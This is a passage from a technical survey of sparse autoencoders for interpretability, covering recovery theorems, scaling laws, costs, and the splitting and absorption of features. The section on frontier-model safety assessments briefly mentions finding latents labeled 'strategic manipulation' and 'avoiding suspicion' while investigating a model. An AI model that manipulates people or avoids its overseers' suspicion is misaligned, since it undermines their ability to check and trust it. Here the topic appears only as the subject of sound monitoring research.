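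The worst case may also be rare. When overlaps have random signs, their errors partly cancel, and the total grows with √*k* rather than *k*. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, uses this to prove the result in the last row of the table, and keeps the constants. For random directions and a set of active features fixed in advance, interference stays below ε for every feature, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

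*n* ≥ (2*k*/ε²) ln(2*d*/δ)

With ε = ½ and a 1% chance of failure, 100 active features out of a million would need about 15,300 dimensions, and 4,096 dimensions would be enough for 26 active features. The formula is conservative, so a real layer might have room for more active features, but a trained model's directions are not random.

### What a one-step encoder loses

An SAE's encoder uses the same weights for every activation, so it is much closer to the linear map than to the optimiser. Its nonlinearity helped greatly in the example of two rare features sharing one dimension. But Garg and colleagues prove that a bias and an increasing activation function do not lower the order of the width required to tell, for every combination of features, which ones are present. An increasing function preserves the ranking of the sums, so wherever it separates "present" from "absent", a plain threshold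 on the sum would too. The proof does not cover TopK, because TopK's cutoff changes from token to token, but TopK still fails whenever an absent feature gets a larger sum than a present one.

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that if two features can be active together, a one-step encoder must make errors even where compressed sensing would recover everything. The encoder's *d* sums all come from the same *n* numbers, so they can vary in only *n* independent ways, and a nonlinearity applied to each sum separately cannot recover every combination of active features. This is why no ReLU encoder could recover both the single features and the pairs in the three-direction example. They call the shortfall an amortisation gap because the SAE does its optimisation once, in training, instead of afresh for each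 activation.

In language models, researchers can measure this gap by keeping an SAE's dictionary and replacing its encoder. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces it with orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the latent that best fits the unexplained remainder and then readjusts the values of all the latents chosen. The gain was largest for a compact dictionary with 293 times fewer learned parameters than a full one. On a scale where 1 means that reconstruction leaves the model's predictive accuracy intact, the score rose by 0.073 on Qwen2.5-3B and by 0.118 on Llama-3.2-1B. Orthogonal matching pursuit processed 13,000 tokens per second on one graphics processor, compared with 1.8 million for the ordinary encoder.

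However, a better encoder cannot make up for wrong directions. In controlled experiments, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that optimising for each input on an SAE's own dictionary did not close the gap, while the same optimiser with the true dictionary recovered the features almost perfectly. They conclude that learning the dictionary is the bottleneck. When they learned the dictionary with a method that also optimises for each input, its features detected concepts better than those of TopK SAEs on all eight Gemma-2-2B datasets tested. But *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) surveys encoders that refine their answer in several steps and finds that their benefit depends on the task, and that better reconstruction does not always come with better probing or interventions.

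It is also an open question how powerful a method for reading features should be. Bricken's group worries that a strong optimiser might recover features that the model itself cannot use, and the bounds give this some support. Vompa replies that transformers can provably perform iterative sparse recovery over several layers, so they could use features packed too densely for an SAE's encoder. The proof does not show that trained models actually do this.

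### When do sparse combinations have only one explanation?

If *W* is unknown, infinitely many dictionaries fit the activations equally well, since *Wz* equals (*WM*)(*M*⁻¹*z*) for any invertible matrix *M*. Most of these dictionaries need many nonzero strengths, so requiring sparsity rules them out. Features are identifiable if the remaining dictionaries differ only in trivial ways, such as reordering the features or doubling a direction while halving its strengths. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that sparsity and the spark condition make individual features recoverable in its model of how representations arise, and that identifiability generally fails when the representation has too little capacity.

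Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, give conditions that work even when the number of features is unknown. In words, each token contains only a few features, a feature that is present is not too weak on average, any two features seldom occur together, and their directions are nearly perpendicular. Formally, strengths are non-negative, each token's list of strengths has length 1, and as *d* grows:

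- the number of active features per token stays below a constant *s*;
- each feature's average strength, over the tokens where it is present, stays above a positive constant;
- for any two features *i* and *j*, the share of tokens containing *i* that also contain *j* is much smaller than 1/√*d*;
- the cosine similarity between any two feature directions tends to zero.

The theorem applies to any other dictionary that satisfies these conditions and explains the same activations exactly. The directions in such a dictionary fall into separate groups, one for each true feature, and some non-negative combination of each group has a cosine similarity of at least 1 − ε with the true direction, where ε tends to zero. A group may contain one direction or several that split the feature between them. The data therefore determine the smallest dictionary but do not exclude larger ones.

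The third condition is very strict. With a million features, 1/√*d* is 0.1%, so if features occurred independently, each would have to be present on fewer than 0.1% of tokens. Features in a hierarchy violate the condition, because a feature for a particular Arabic word would always occur together with the feature for Arabic script.

### Do the true features have the lowest loss?

Even if the data single out the true features, an SAE only minimises its loss, and a wrong dictionary might do that equally well. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse an SAE with shared encoder and decoder weights, no biases and no sparsity penalty. They find that the true directions minimise the loss if features are independent and extremely rare, no two directions overlap positively, and there are at least as many latents as features. In symbols, with *m* latents,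 a probability *p* that a feature is active, and an encoder matrix *A*, the loss is

E‖*h* − *A*ᵀσ(*Ah*)‖²

where σ is the encoder's nonlinearity. If ⟨*wᵢ*, *wⱼ*⟩ ≤ 0 for every pair and *m* ≥ *d*, then as *p* → 0 the matrix *Wᵀ*, filled out with zero rows, minimises this loss, and the latents equal the true strengths. If *m* = *d*, this solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. The proof works because, in the limit, a token with any active feature almost always has just one, so nothing interferes. That is a long way from 100 active features.

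Away from the limit, an SAE can have the right directions and still give the wrong strengths. One of the paper's examples has three features in two dimensions. The first feature has its own dimension, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second. Their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE's latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second feature, which is the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third appears absent.

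Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, allow the encoder and decoder to differ, as they do in most current SAEs. When features are rare enough that they seldom occur together, the loss is approximately a weighted sum of the errors on each feature alone. It is zero exactly when

*wᵢ* = *D*σ(*Ewᵢ*) for every feature *i*

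where *E* is the encoder and *D* the decoder. With more latents than features, these equations have many solutions, and some contain none of the true directions. Two perpendicular features are enough to see how this can happen. Let the encoder's rows be (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the decoder's columns (⅔, −⅓) and (−⅓, ⅔). Each feature then activates both latents, and the SAE rebuilds it exactly, although both decoder directions are about 27 degrees away from the truth. This solution uses two latents for one feature. If the SAE could use only one latent at a time, it could reach zero loss only by having each true direction in its decoder. The danger therefore depends on allowing more active latents than there are active features, and researchers have to choose the first number without knowing the second.

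A sparsity penalty does not guarantee the right answer either. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) gives a counterexample in 100 dimensions. Each data point is either *μ* or −*μ*, with equal probability, plus random noise of variance 1 in every dimension. The vector *μ* has length 2, which is enough to tell the two clusters apart more than 95% of the time. The natural dictionary has two latents, one per cluster, but an SAE with 1,000 latents achieves a lower training loss, penalty included. The extra latents probably lower the loss by partly fitting the noise. The average squared length of a data point is 104, of which two latents along *μ* and −*μ* can account for at most 5. The other 99 is noise in the remaining dimensions. The theorems avoid this problem by assuming that activations contain only sparse features.

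### Can training reach them?

Training can get stuck before it finds a good solution. Tang and colleagues describe a case with two perpendicular features in which one latent responds to both and the other is dead. The live latent reconstructs each feature as the average of the two, (½, ½). A perfect solution exists, but small changes to the encoder alone, or to the decoder alone, don't improve the reconstruction. The paper uses such traps to explain why resetting dead latents helps. It also proposes tying some latents to directions known in advance, which improved recovery but requires prior knowledge that an unsupervised method was meant to do without.

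Chen and colleagues prove that a training procedure succeeds. Besides their identifiability conditions, they assume that the feature directions are random, that every feature is about equally common and strong enough, and that the biases stay fixed within a certain range. With high probability, each feature then gets a latent whose cosine similarity to it approaches 1 within a constant number of steps. To make the proof tractable, they also scale the SAE's output down so far that the latents train independently. Many latents can then learn the same feature, so the theorem requires at least *d*^1.5 latents for *d* features, ignoring lower-order terms, or a billion latents for a million features. In simulations where latents could influence each other, far fewer were enough.

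### Which assumptions hold for language models?

| Assumption | Results that need it | What is known about language models |
|---|---|---|
| Activations are sums of feature directions, with little else | All | Supported for many individual concepts, but not for whole activations |
| Few features are active per token | All | Not measured directly |
| Features seldom occur together | Chen and colleagues | Implausible for related or nested concepts |
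| Directions are nearly perpendicular, or never overlap positively | Chen and colleagues; Cui and colleagues | Doubtful, since small networks trained on text statistics gave related words overlapping directions |
| No small set of directions is linearly dependent | Compressed sensing | Cannot be checked without the true directions |
| There are at least as many latents as features | Cui and colleagues | Unknown, since nobody has counted the features |

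An SAE cannot be used to test the condition in the second row, because the average number of active latents depends on a setting the researcher chose. Testing the directions in a learned dictionary would not settle the fifth row either, because that condition concerns the model's own directions. Computing the spark of a large matrix is also usually infeasible. As Shi and colleagues observe, a recovery theorem applies to a real model only if its assumptions hold there or a further result covers their violation, and finding a latent with a recognisable label is not evidence for either.

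Better access to the model might make some of these assumptions unnecessary. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 result by Liu on functions that are sums of many terms, each depending on the input along only one direction. An algorithm that can choose the inputs and observe noisy outputs can recover those directions, even when they outnumber the input's dimensions, if they meet certain non-degeneracy conditions. Anyone who can run a model can choose what to feed into its layers, but an SAE learns only from the activations its training text produces.

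## How far has the method been scaled, and at what cost?

An SAE needs at least as many latents as the model has features, and nobody knows how many that is. The 2023 studies used only very small models, so they provided little evidence about this number. Companies have since trained dictionaries with tens of millions of latents and applied the method to a model with 671 billion parameters. Larger dictionaries cover more concepts and reconstruct activations more accurately, but each further improvement takes much more compute than the last.

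### The large runs

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They used the residual stream at the middle layer, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages, and even in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. But 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, leaving about 12 million in use.

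Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-latent SAE on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. About 15 million of its latents were live, more than in the nominally larger Claude dictionary. To measure how much the reconstruction lost, they substituted it for the real activations in GPT-4, which then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on an older measure that uses the damage from setting the activations to zero as its baseline. That measure is too generous, because zeroing the residual stream ruins the model and makes even a poor reconstruction look good.

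Each of these runs covered one layer of a model that outsiders cannot inspect. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of Google's open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It also covers three layers of the 27B model. The suite has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity, and more than 30 million latents, many of which probably overlap. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) does the same for five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and adds transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate what an MLP block computes.

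The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers the residual stream at every layer of seven Qwen models. The largest are a 27-billion-parameter model and a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. Almost all of the SAEs had a negligible number of dead latents.

| Language model | Layers covered | Largest dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | The middle layer | 34 million latents |
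| GPT-4 | One, five sixths of the way through | 16 million |
| Gemma 2 9B | All 42 | 131,072 at every layer, 1 million at three |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3 of 46 | 131,072 |
| Gemma 3 27B | All | 262,144 at every layer, 1 million at four |
| Qwen3.5-27B | All 64 | About 80,000 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | All 40 | About 128,000 |

Researchers have so far had to choose between a very large dictionary at one layer and much smaller ones at every layer. Following a computation through a model requires dictionaries at many layers, but small dictionaries leave out rarer concepts.

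Coverage is more limited for still larger open models. The interpretability company Goodfire trained SAEs on Llama 3.3 70B, and its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* explores the latents at one intermediate layer. The company withdrew its public demonstration and interface in February 2026. Its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* announced two open SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. By early 2026 Goodfire could collect 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters, according to its *interpretability infra at frontier scale*.

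Anthropic has used SAEs in safety assessments of its own frontier models. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) lists SAE latents among several interpretability methods that Anthropic tried as practical tools for investigating the model's behavior. Its next such assessment was of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026 as its most capable model so far. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods used on that model, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model. Investigators used gradients to find the latents that most influenced the model's behavior, including ones labeled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". These assessments show that SAEs can be trained on frontier models and produce latents that investigators want to look at, but they provide little evidence of how much of the model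 the SAEs capture.

### How error falls with size

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, that relates error to size or compute. Here, the error is the share of variance the SAE leaves unexplained, calculated as its mean squared error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation.

If *C* is the compute spent on the SAE, as a fraction of what GPT-4's pretraining took, Gao's group found that the lowest error achievable on GPT-4 activations was roughly

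error = 0.09 + 0.056 *C*^(−0.084)

Halving the second term takes nearly 4,000 times as much compute, and the first term is constant. If the formula held at that scale, an SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining would leave about 15% of the variance at one layer unexplained.

A second formula covers SAEs trained until they stop improving, with *n* latents in total and *k* active on each token:

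error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln *k* − 0.017 ln *n* − 0.042 ln *k* ln *n*) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*)

Only the first part depends on *n*, so the second is the error that would remain in an infinitely large dictionary.

| Active latents | Error with 100,000 latents | Error with unlimited latents |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 512 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Allowing more active latents lowers the values in both columns, but it also weakens the sparsity that is supposed to make the latents meaningful. The floor here is higher than the 0.09 in the compute formula, which is a reason not to take either constant too literally. Still, both formulas fitted the data substantially better with a floor than without one. The group had not expected this, and suggested that activations might contain unstructured noise or some structure that sparse latents cannot capture.

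Larger language models are harder to decompose. In the GPT-4 family, autoencoders with 32 active latents needed more total latents to reach the same error on bigger models, and the error fell more slowly as latents were added. A bigger dictionary can also do worse at a given sparsity. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* found that, in Alibaba's SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B, dictionaries of 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less reliably than dictionaries of 16,000 when their reconstructions replaced attention outputs.

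Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked more closely at what remains. They used the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B that had about 60 active latents, in sizes from 16,384 latents to a million. For *n* latents, Engels and colleagues fitted

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 *n*^(−0.317)

| Latents | Part that shrinks | Unexplained share |
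|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.22 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.004 | 0.19 |

Going from 16,384 latents to a million removes 9 percentage points of unexplained variance. A further thousandfold increase would remove only 3 more, but this is an extrapolation, since the largest SAE in the fit had a million latents. The formula also describes only one layer of one model at one level of sparsity.

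### What is in the unexplained remainder?

Researchers call the remainder the "dark matter" of SAEs. If it consisted only of features the dictionary had not yet learned, a large enough dictionary would capture all of it. A floor above zero suggests that some of it is not made up of unlearned features.

Engels and colleagues tested whether an SAE's error vector, the activation minus its reconstruction, can be predicted from the activation. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which SAEs reconstruct more accurately. This left about 247,000 activations. They fit the best linear map from activation to error on 150,000 of these and tested it on the rest. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A separate linear probe, which predicted only the squared length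 of the error, explained 70% to 95% of the variance in that length.

SAEs seem mostly to fail to learn some sizeable regions of activation space. The group checked that the linear map was not mostly undoing the shrinkage of latents' values instead. Larger SAEs reduce the error but tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

The linear map divides the remainder into a part it can predict, called linear error, and a part it cannot, called nonlinear error. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, nonlinear error stayed at about 12% of the activation's variance whatever the size of the dictionary. With a million latents, the unexplained 22% therefore breaks down as follows:

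| Part of the remainder | Share of the activation's variance |
|---|---|
| Linear error that would disappear with more latents | 3% |
| Linear error that would remain | 6% |
| Nonlinear error | 12% |

The figures add up to 22% before rounding and are extrapolated from both trends. If those trends continue, only about a seventh of the remainder consists of features that a larger dictionary would find.

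Three further tests suggest that nonlinear error differs in kind from linear error. First, if an error is a sum of missing features with nearly perpendicular directions, each feature adds its own amount to the error's squared length, so a linear probe should predict that squared length well. Probes predicted it less well for nonlinear error than for linear error. Second, new SAEs trained only on the nonlinear error had higher reconstruction error and less interpretable latents than SAEs trained on the linear error. Third, when the group put each part of the error back into the model, its predictions improved in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear error is not just noise with no effect on the model's predictions.

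The encoder's one-step shortcut is not the main source of the nonlinear error. Keeping the dictionary but optimising the latent values separately for each activation reduced this error only very slightly. Predicting part of it from the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers reduced it more. Some of the missing information is therefore available elsewhere in the model, but these results do not establish what the nonlinear error represents. It could reflect curved or multidimensional features, or dense noise.

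The unexplained share can also be misleading when a few activations are extremely large, because they dominate the average. *Qwen-Scope* filtered out such activations during training. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a layer 7 SAE from that suite on Qwen3-8B-Base with the large activations left in. The unexplained share was above 1, which is worse than always guessing the average activation. Most of the large activations occur at the first token of a text, so the SAE may still work well on other tokens. But explained-variance figures from different suites are comparable only if they exclude the same tokens.

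### Rare concepts

Reconstruction error is a poor measure of whether a dictionary contains a particular rare concept, because a concept that almost never occurs contributes almost nothing to the average error. Templeton and colleagues therefore tested for individual concepts directly. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short phrase naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents with the highest values on the last token. Claude described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions was specific to the concept.

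Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even the dictionary with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The dictionary therefore lacks separate latents for some of what the model has learned.

The group then tested whether 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) had their own latents, and compared the results with how often each concept's name appeared in text like the SAE's training data. The chance that a concept had its own latent depended closely on this frequency, and was 50% when the frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The pattern was similar in all four categories and all three dictionaries.

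| Latents | Dead | Live | Frequency for roughly an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | About 1 million | 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | About 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | About 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. The evidence comes from concepts with one-word names, which the group counted with a text search that also picked up other meanings, such as "lead" the verb. An abstract concept like deception has no single name to count, so it is less clear how the rule applies.

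A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton's group point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, but anyone searching the dictionary for New York City would have to know to look for that combination. Not every added latent covers a new concept. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, although the two larger dictionaries also had latents for earthquakes that had no counterpart in the smallest.

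Templeton and colleagues thought it "quite likely" that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, even in the one layer they studied. They expected finding every feature in all layers to take much more compute than training the model had, and called this untenable.

The compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the number of training tokens. Going from 12 million live latents to a billion is an 83-fold increase. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, the training data must also grow 83-fold, so compute grows nearly 7,000-fold for a single layer. Gao's group found that the tokens needed on GPT-4 grew more slowly, as *n*^0.65, which would increase compute about 1,500-fold. But they note that this trend must eventually break down, because each latent would otherwise receive less and less training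 signal. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would have come up only about 40 times in their 40 billion training tokens.

### What the work costs, and how to cut it

Gemma Scope used more than 20% of the compute that trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind (2024), this was about 15% of the compute that trained Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute that generated some of that model's training targets.

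Eight billion activations from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes. Activations from all sites and layers of the 2B and 9B models took up about 17 pebibytes, and Gemma Scope stored about 20 pebibytes in total. Gemma Scope 2 stored about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as running the language model once more to regenerate them. Training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B without delays also requires reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk.

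**Training at every layer.** An SAE with 131,072 latents took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 activations on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, so training on 8 billion activations takes about a day. Training one such SAE for each of the three sites in all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B would take the eight chips about four months, and each additional level of sparsity would take another four. Alibaba's team used less hardware, 14 graphics processors, and covered every layer of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B but only the first nine of Qwen3-8B.

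Some tools span several layers, because a feature may be spread across them. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent that reads from one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of many layers, so the number of connections grows quadratically with the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues used software that exploits the sparsity of the latents to make the computation grow roughly linearly instead. The number of parameters still grows quadratically, and they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. They shortened training by initializing their multi-layer tools from SAEs and transcoders already trained on single layers.

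Labelling each latent takes at least two calls to a language model, so 12 million live latents would take at least 24 million calls. Checking that a description is not too broad is more expensive, because the model has to process many texts on which the latent is inactive. Gao and colleagues found this too expensive with GPT-4 and switched to a program that summarises each latent as a set of short word patterns with wildcards. The program is far cheaper, but it cannot express concepts with no fixed wording, such as sarcasm.

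**Retraining after the model changes.** Companies update their models often, and an SAE describes the version whose activations it was trained on. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned copies of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on four tasks, using at most 2,000 examples for each. The activations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 to the originals, but the latent values from the original SAE changed much more, with similarity falling as low as 0.557 at layer 22. This doesn't prove that the SAE had stopped working. The latents may have picked up real changes in the model, or small shifts in the activations may have pushed many latents across their thresholds. Either way, investigators would have to check whether the old labels still applied.

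For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues trained the base models' SAEs further on conversations rather than starting from scratch. This made training faster, and earlier work at Google DeepMind had found that most latents carry over from base to chat models.

Avoiding dead latents also saves compute, since nearly two thirds of the latents in the largest dictionary Templeton's group trained went unused. The compact dictionary from the expander SAE work saves parameters, but that alone does not reduce the amount of text needed to encounter a rare concept. Templeton and colleagues suggested two other approaches. A mixture-of-experts SAE would use only part of its dictionary on each token, and an SAE trained with gradient information from the language model might learn rare features from less data.

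Savings like these make it practical to cover every layer of a mid-sized model with modest dictionaries. They fall well short of the thousandfold or greater savings that once-in-a-billion concepts would require, and none removes the floor in the scaling laws. McDougall and colleagues write that they have become less excited about research into new SAE architectures and more interested in using existing ones to analyse large circuits and debug strange model behaviour.

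## Does it find the model's own units?

Even a dictionary with a latent for every concept could divide activations differently from the model. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations from a few latents, and the latents that do this best are not always the model's features. Researchers have found that training splits, absorbs or merges features in systematic ways. They have also found that many latents reappear when they retrain or enlarge an SAE, which suggests that those latents reflect something real in the activations. But a distortion caused by the training objective would reappear too, so repetition alone can't show that a latent is one of the model's own units.

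### Splitting

When a dictionary grows, several specific latents often replace a general one. Researchers call this feature splitting. Bricken's group saw a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into three latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. *A is for Absorption* reports a mild case in a Gemma Scope dictionary, where one latent responds to tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens that start with an uppercase "L". Anyone who wants the general concept can combine the two.

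Splitting may reveal finer structure in the model, but the training objective also encourages it where no such structure exists. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any colored shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active at a time. The larger dictionary is sparser, so the training objective favors it even if the network treats color and shape independently. Similarly, in the earlier example of two noisy clusters, an SAE with 1,000 latents reaches a lower loss than one with two.

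A less benign case comes from GPT-2 small. Shi and colleagues describe a study of sentences with two names, where a name's position has only two possible values. The dictionary spread this one attribute over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no evident common meaning. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents play different roles in the model.

### Absorption

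In absorption, a specific latent activates in place of a general one. This is harder to notice than splitting because the general latent's strongest examples still fit its description. *A is for Absorption* proves that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty whenever one feature occurs only together with another.

Let *w*₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and *w*₂ the direction for the word "short". Suppose that the two are perpendicular and have length 1, and that each feature has strength 1 when present. Since "short" starts with S, the second feature never occurs without the first. Now take an SAE with two latents and no biases, and let δ be any number from 0 to 1:

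- the encoder's rows are *w*₁ − δ*w*₂ and *w*₂;
- the decoder's columns are *w*₁ and *w*₂ + δ*w*₁.

At δ = 0, each latent matches one feature. The table gives the result for any δ.

| Activation | First latent | Second latent | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*₁ (another S word) | 1 | 0 | *w*₁ |
| *w*₁ + *w*₂ ("short") | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)*w*₁ + *w*₂ + δ*w*₁ = *w*₁ + *w*₂ |

The reconstruction is perfect in both rows, whatever the value of δ. But if the first row occurs with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, the average sum of the latent values is

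*p* + *q*(2 − δ)

which falls as δ rises. The penalty is lowest at δ = 1, where the "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short" and the "short" latent adds the missing direction itself.

The proof lets the second decoder column grow longer than 1, which is normally not allowed when SAEs are trained with an L1 penalty. But even with the column rescaled to length 1, the sum for "short" is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to about 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1, so the penalty still favors absorption over the correct solution. The proof has a more serious limit, which Shi and colleagues point out. It compares only SAEs of this one form, so it does not establish that the best possible SAE absorbs features.

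Training experiments suggest that absorption happens anyway. The researchers trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two. Varying the general feature's strength made the absorption partial. Its latent had a value of 0.22 instead of 1, and switched off completely when the feature's strength fell to 0.75. Because all four directions were perpendicular, these results show that the method can fail even when nothing is in superposition.

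A real example is in a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent appears to detect tokens that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 would mean that it finds every such token with no false positives. Yet it is inactive on "short", a word the model can spell, and a latent for variants of "short" is active instead. This second latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first latent's. But its activation on "short" is about five times as large, so it contributes a similar amount of the probe's direction.

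The researchers then removed each latent in turn while the model named the word's first letter. According to Shi and colleagues, removing the "short" latent reduced the model's score for S, relative to its average score for other letters, by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared once the researchers took the "starts with S" direction out of the "short" latent. This is good evidence that, in this case, the specific latent supplied the first-letter information in place of the general one.

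It is less clear how common the problem is. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, average absorption rates for first letters reached about 0.35 and were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. The measure counts a case only if the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates, so it probably misses many cases. But its thresholds were chosen by hand, and it covers only spelling. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the information to a different token.

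Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduce absorption. The drop described earlier, from 0.49 to 0.05, comes from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), which compared the design with BatchTopK in dictionaries of 65,536 latents, with an average of 40 active. Splitting also fell, from three latents per first letter to one.

They also followed a latent for female words in a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, it responded to "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, it no longer responded to those two names, which now had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for the names, but its general latent for female words still responded to them. It took about 50% longer to train than an ordinary SAE.

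### Hedging

While wide dictionaries encourage absorption, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features together. Reconstruction error causes this mixing, because it is lower when one latent rebuilds two features badly than when it rebuilds one perfectly and ignores the other.

Take the same general and specific features, but allow only one latent. Suppose that the general feature occurs alone 30% of the time and the two occur together 10% of the time. If the latent's direction tilts by an angle θ from the general feature towards the specific one, and the encoder and decoder share it, the average squared error is

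0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

The correct latent, with θ = 0, has an error of 0.1, but the error is smallest, at 0.07, when θ is about 17 degrees. A stronger L1 penalty does not fix this, because the specific feature occurs only when the latent is already active. If the features are correlated but the second can occur without the first, a strong enough penalty can prevent the mixing. If they tend not to occur together, the latent picks up a negative amount of the second feature, and again the penalty does not help.

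To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and his co-authors added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had been mixing in features that now had their own latents, the old latents' directions should shift along those of the new ones. They measured this shift and subtracted the shift along random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, the difference was far larger for dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it remained above zero even with 65,536. In one case, they added a single latent, which came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

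Matryoshka SAEs are vulnerable to hedging because their innermost groups are very narrow dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues reduced hedging by giving the smaller groups less weight in the loss. In a toy model, absorption and hedging then nearly cancelled out. On Gemma 2 2B, multiplying the weight by about 0.75 at each step inward improved several scores over both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs. But no single weighting can balance absorption and hedging for every feature.

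Whether a mixed latent is a mistake also depends on the model. The toy networks in the first section represented correlated features with overlapping directions, and a real model might merge some correlated features. Shi and colleagues observe that a dictionary that copied such a merger would describe the model correctly, even though it would not match a list of human concepts.

### Are latents unique and indivisible?

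Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit can be divided further). They tested SAEs of different sizes, mostly on GPT-2 small.

The test of completeness moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated latents already there. Others improved it by adding information the smaller dictionary had missed. The directions of these latents usually had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 of the next smaller one. One of the 657 responds to the phrase "make sure". These results fit the evidence that larger dictionaries cover more concepts.

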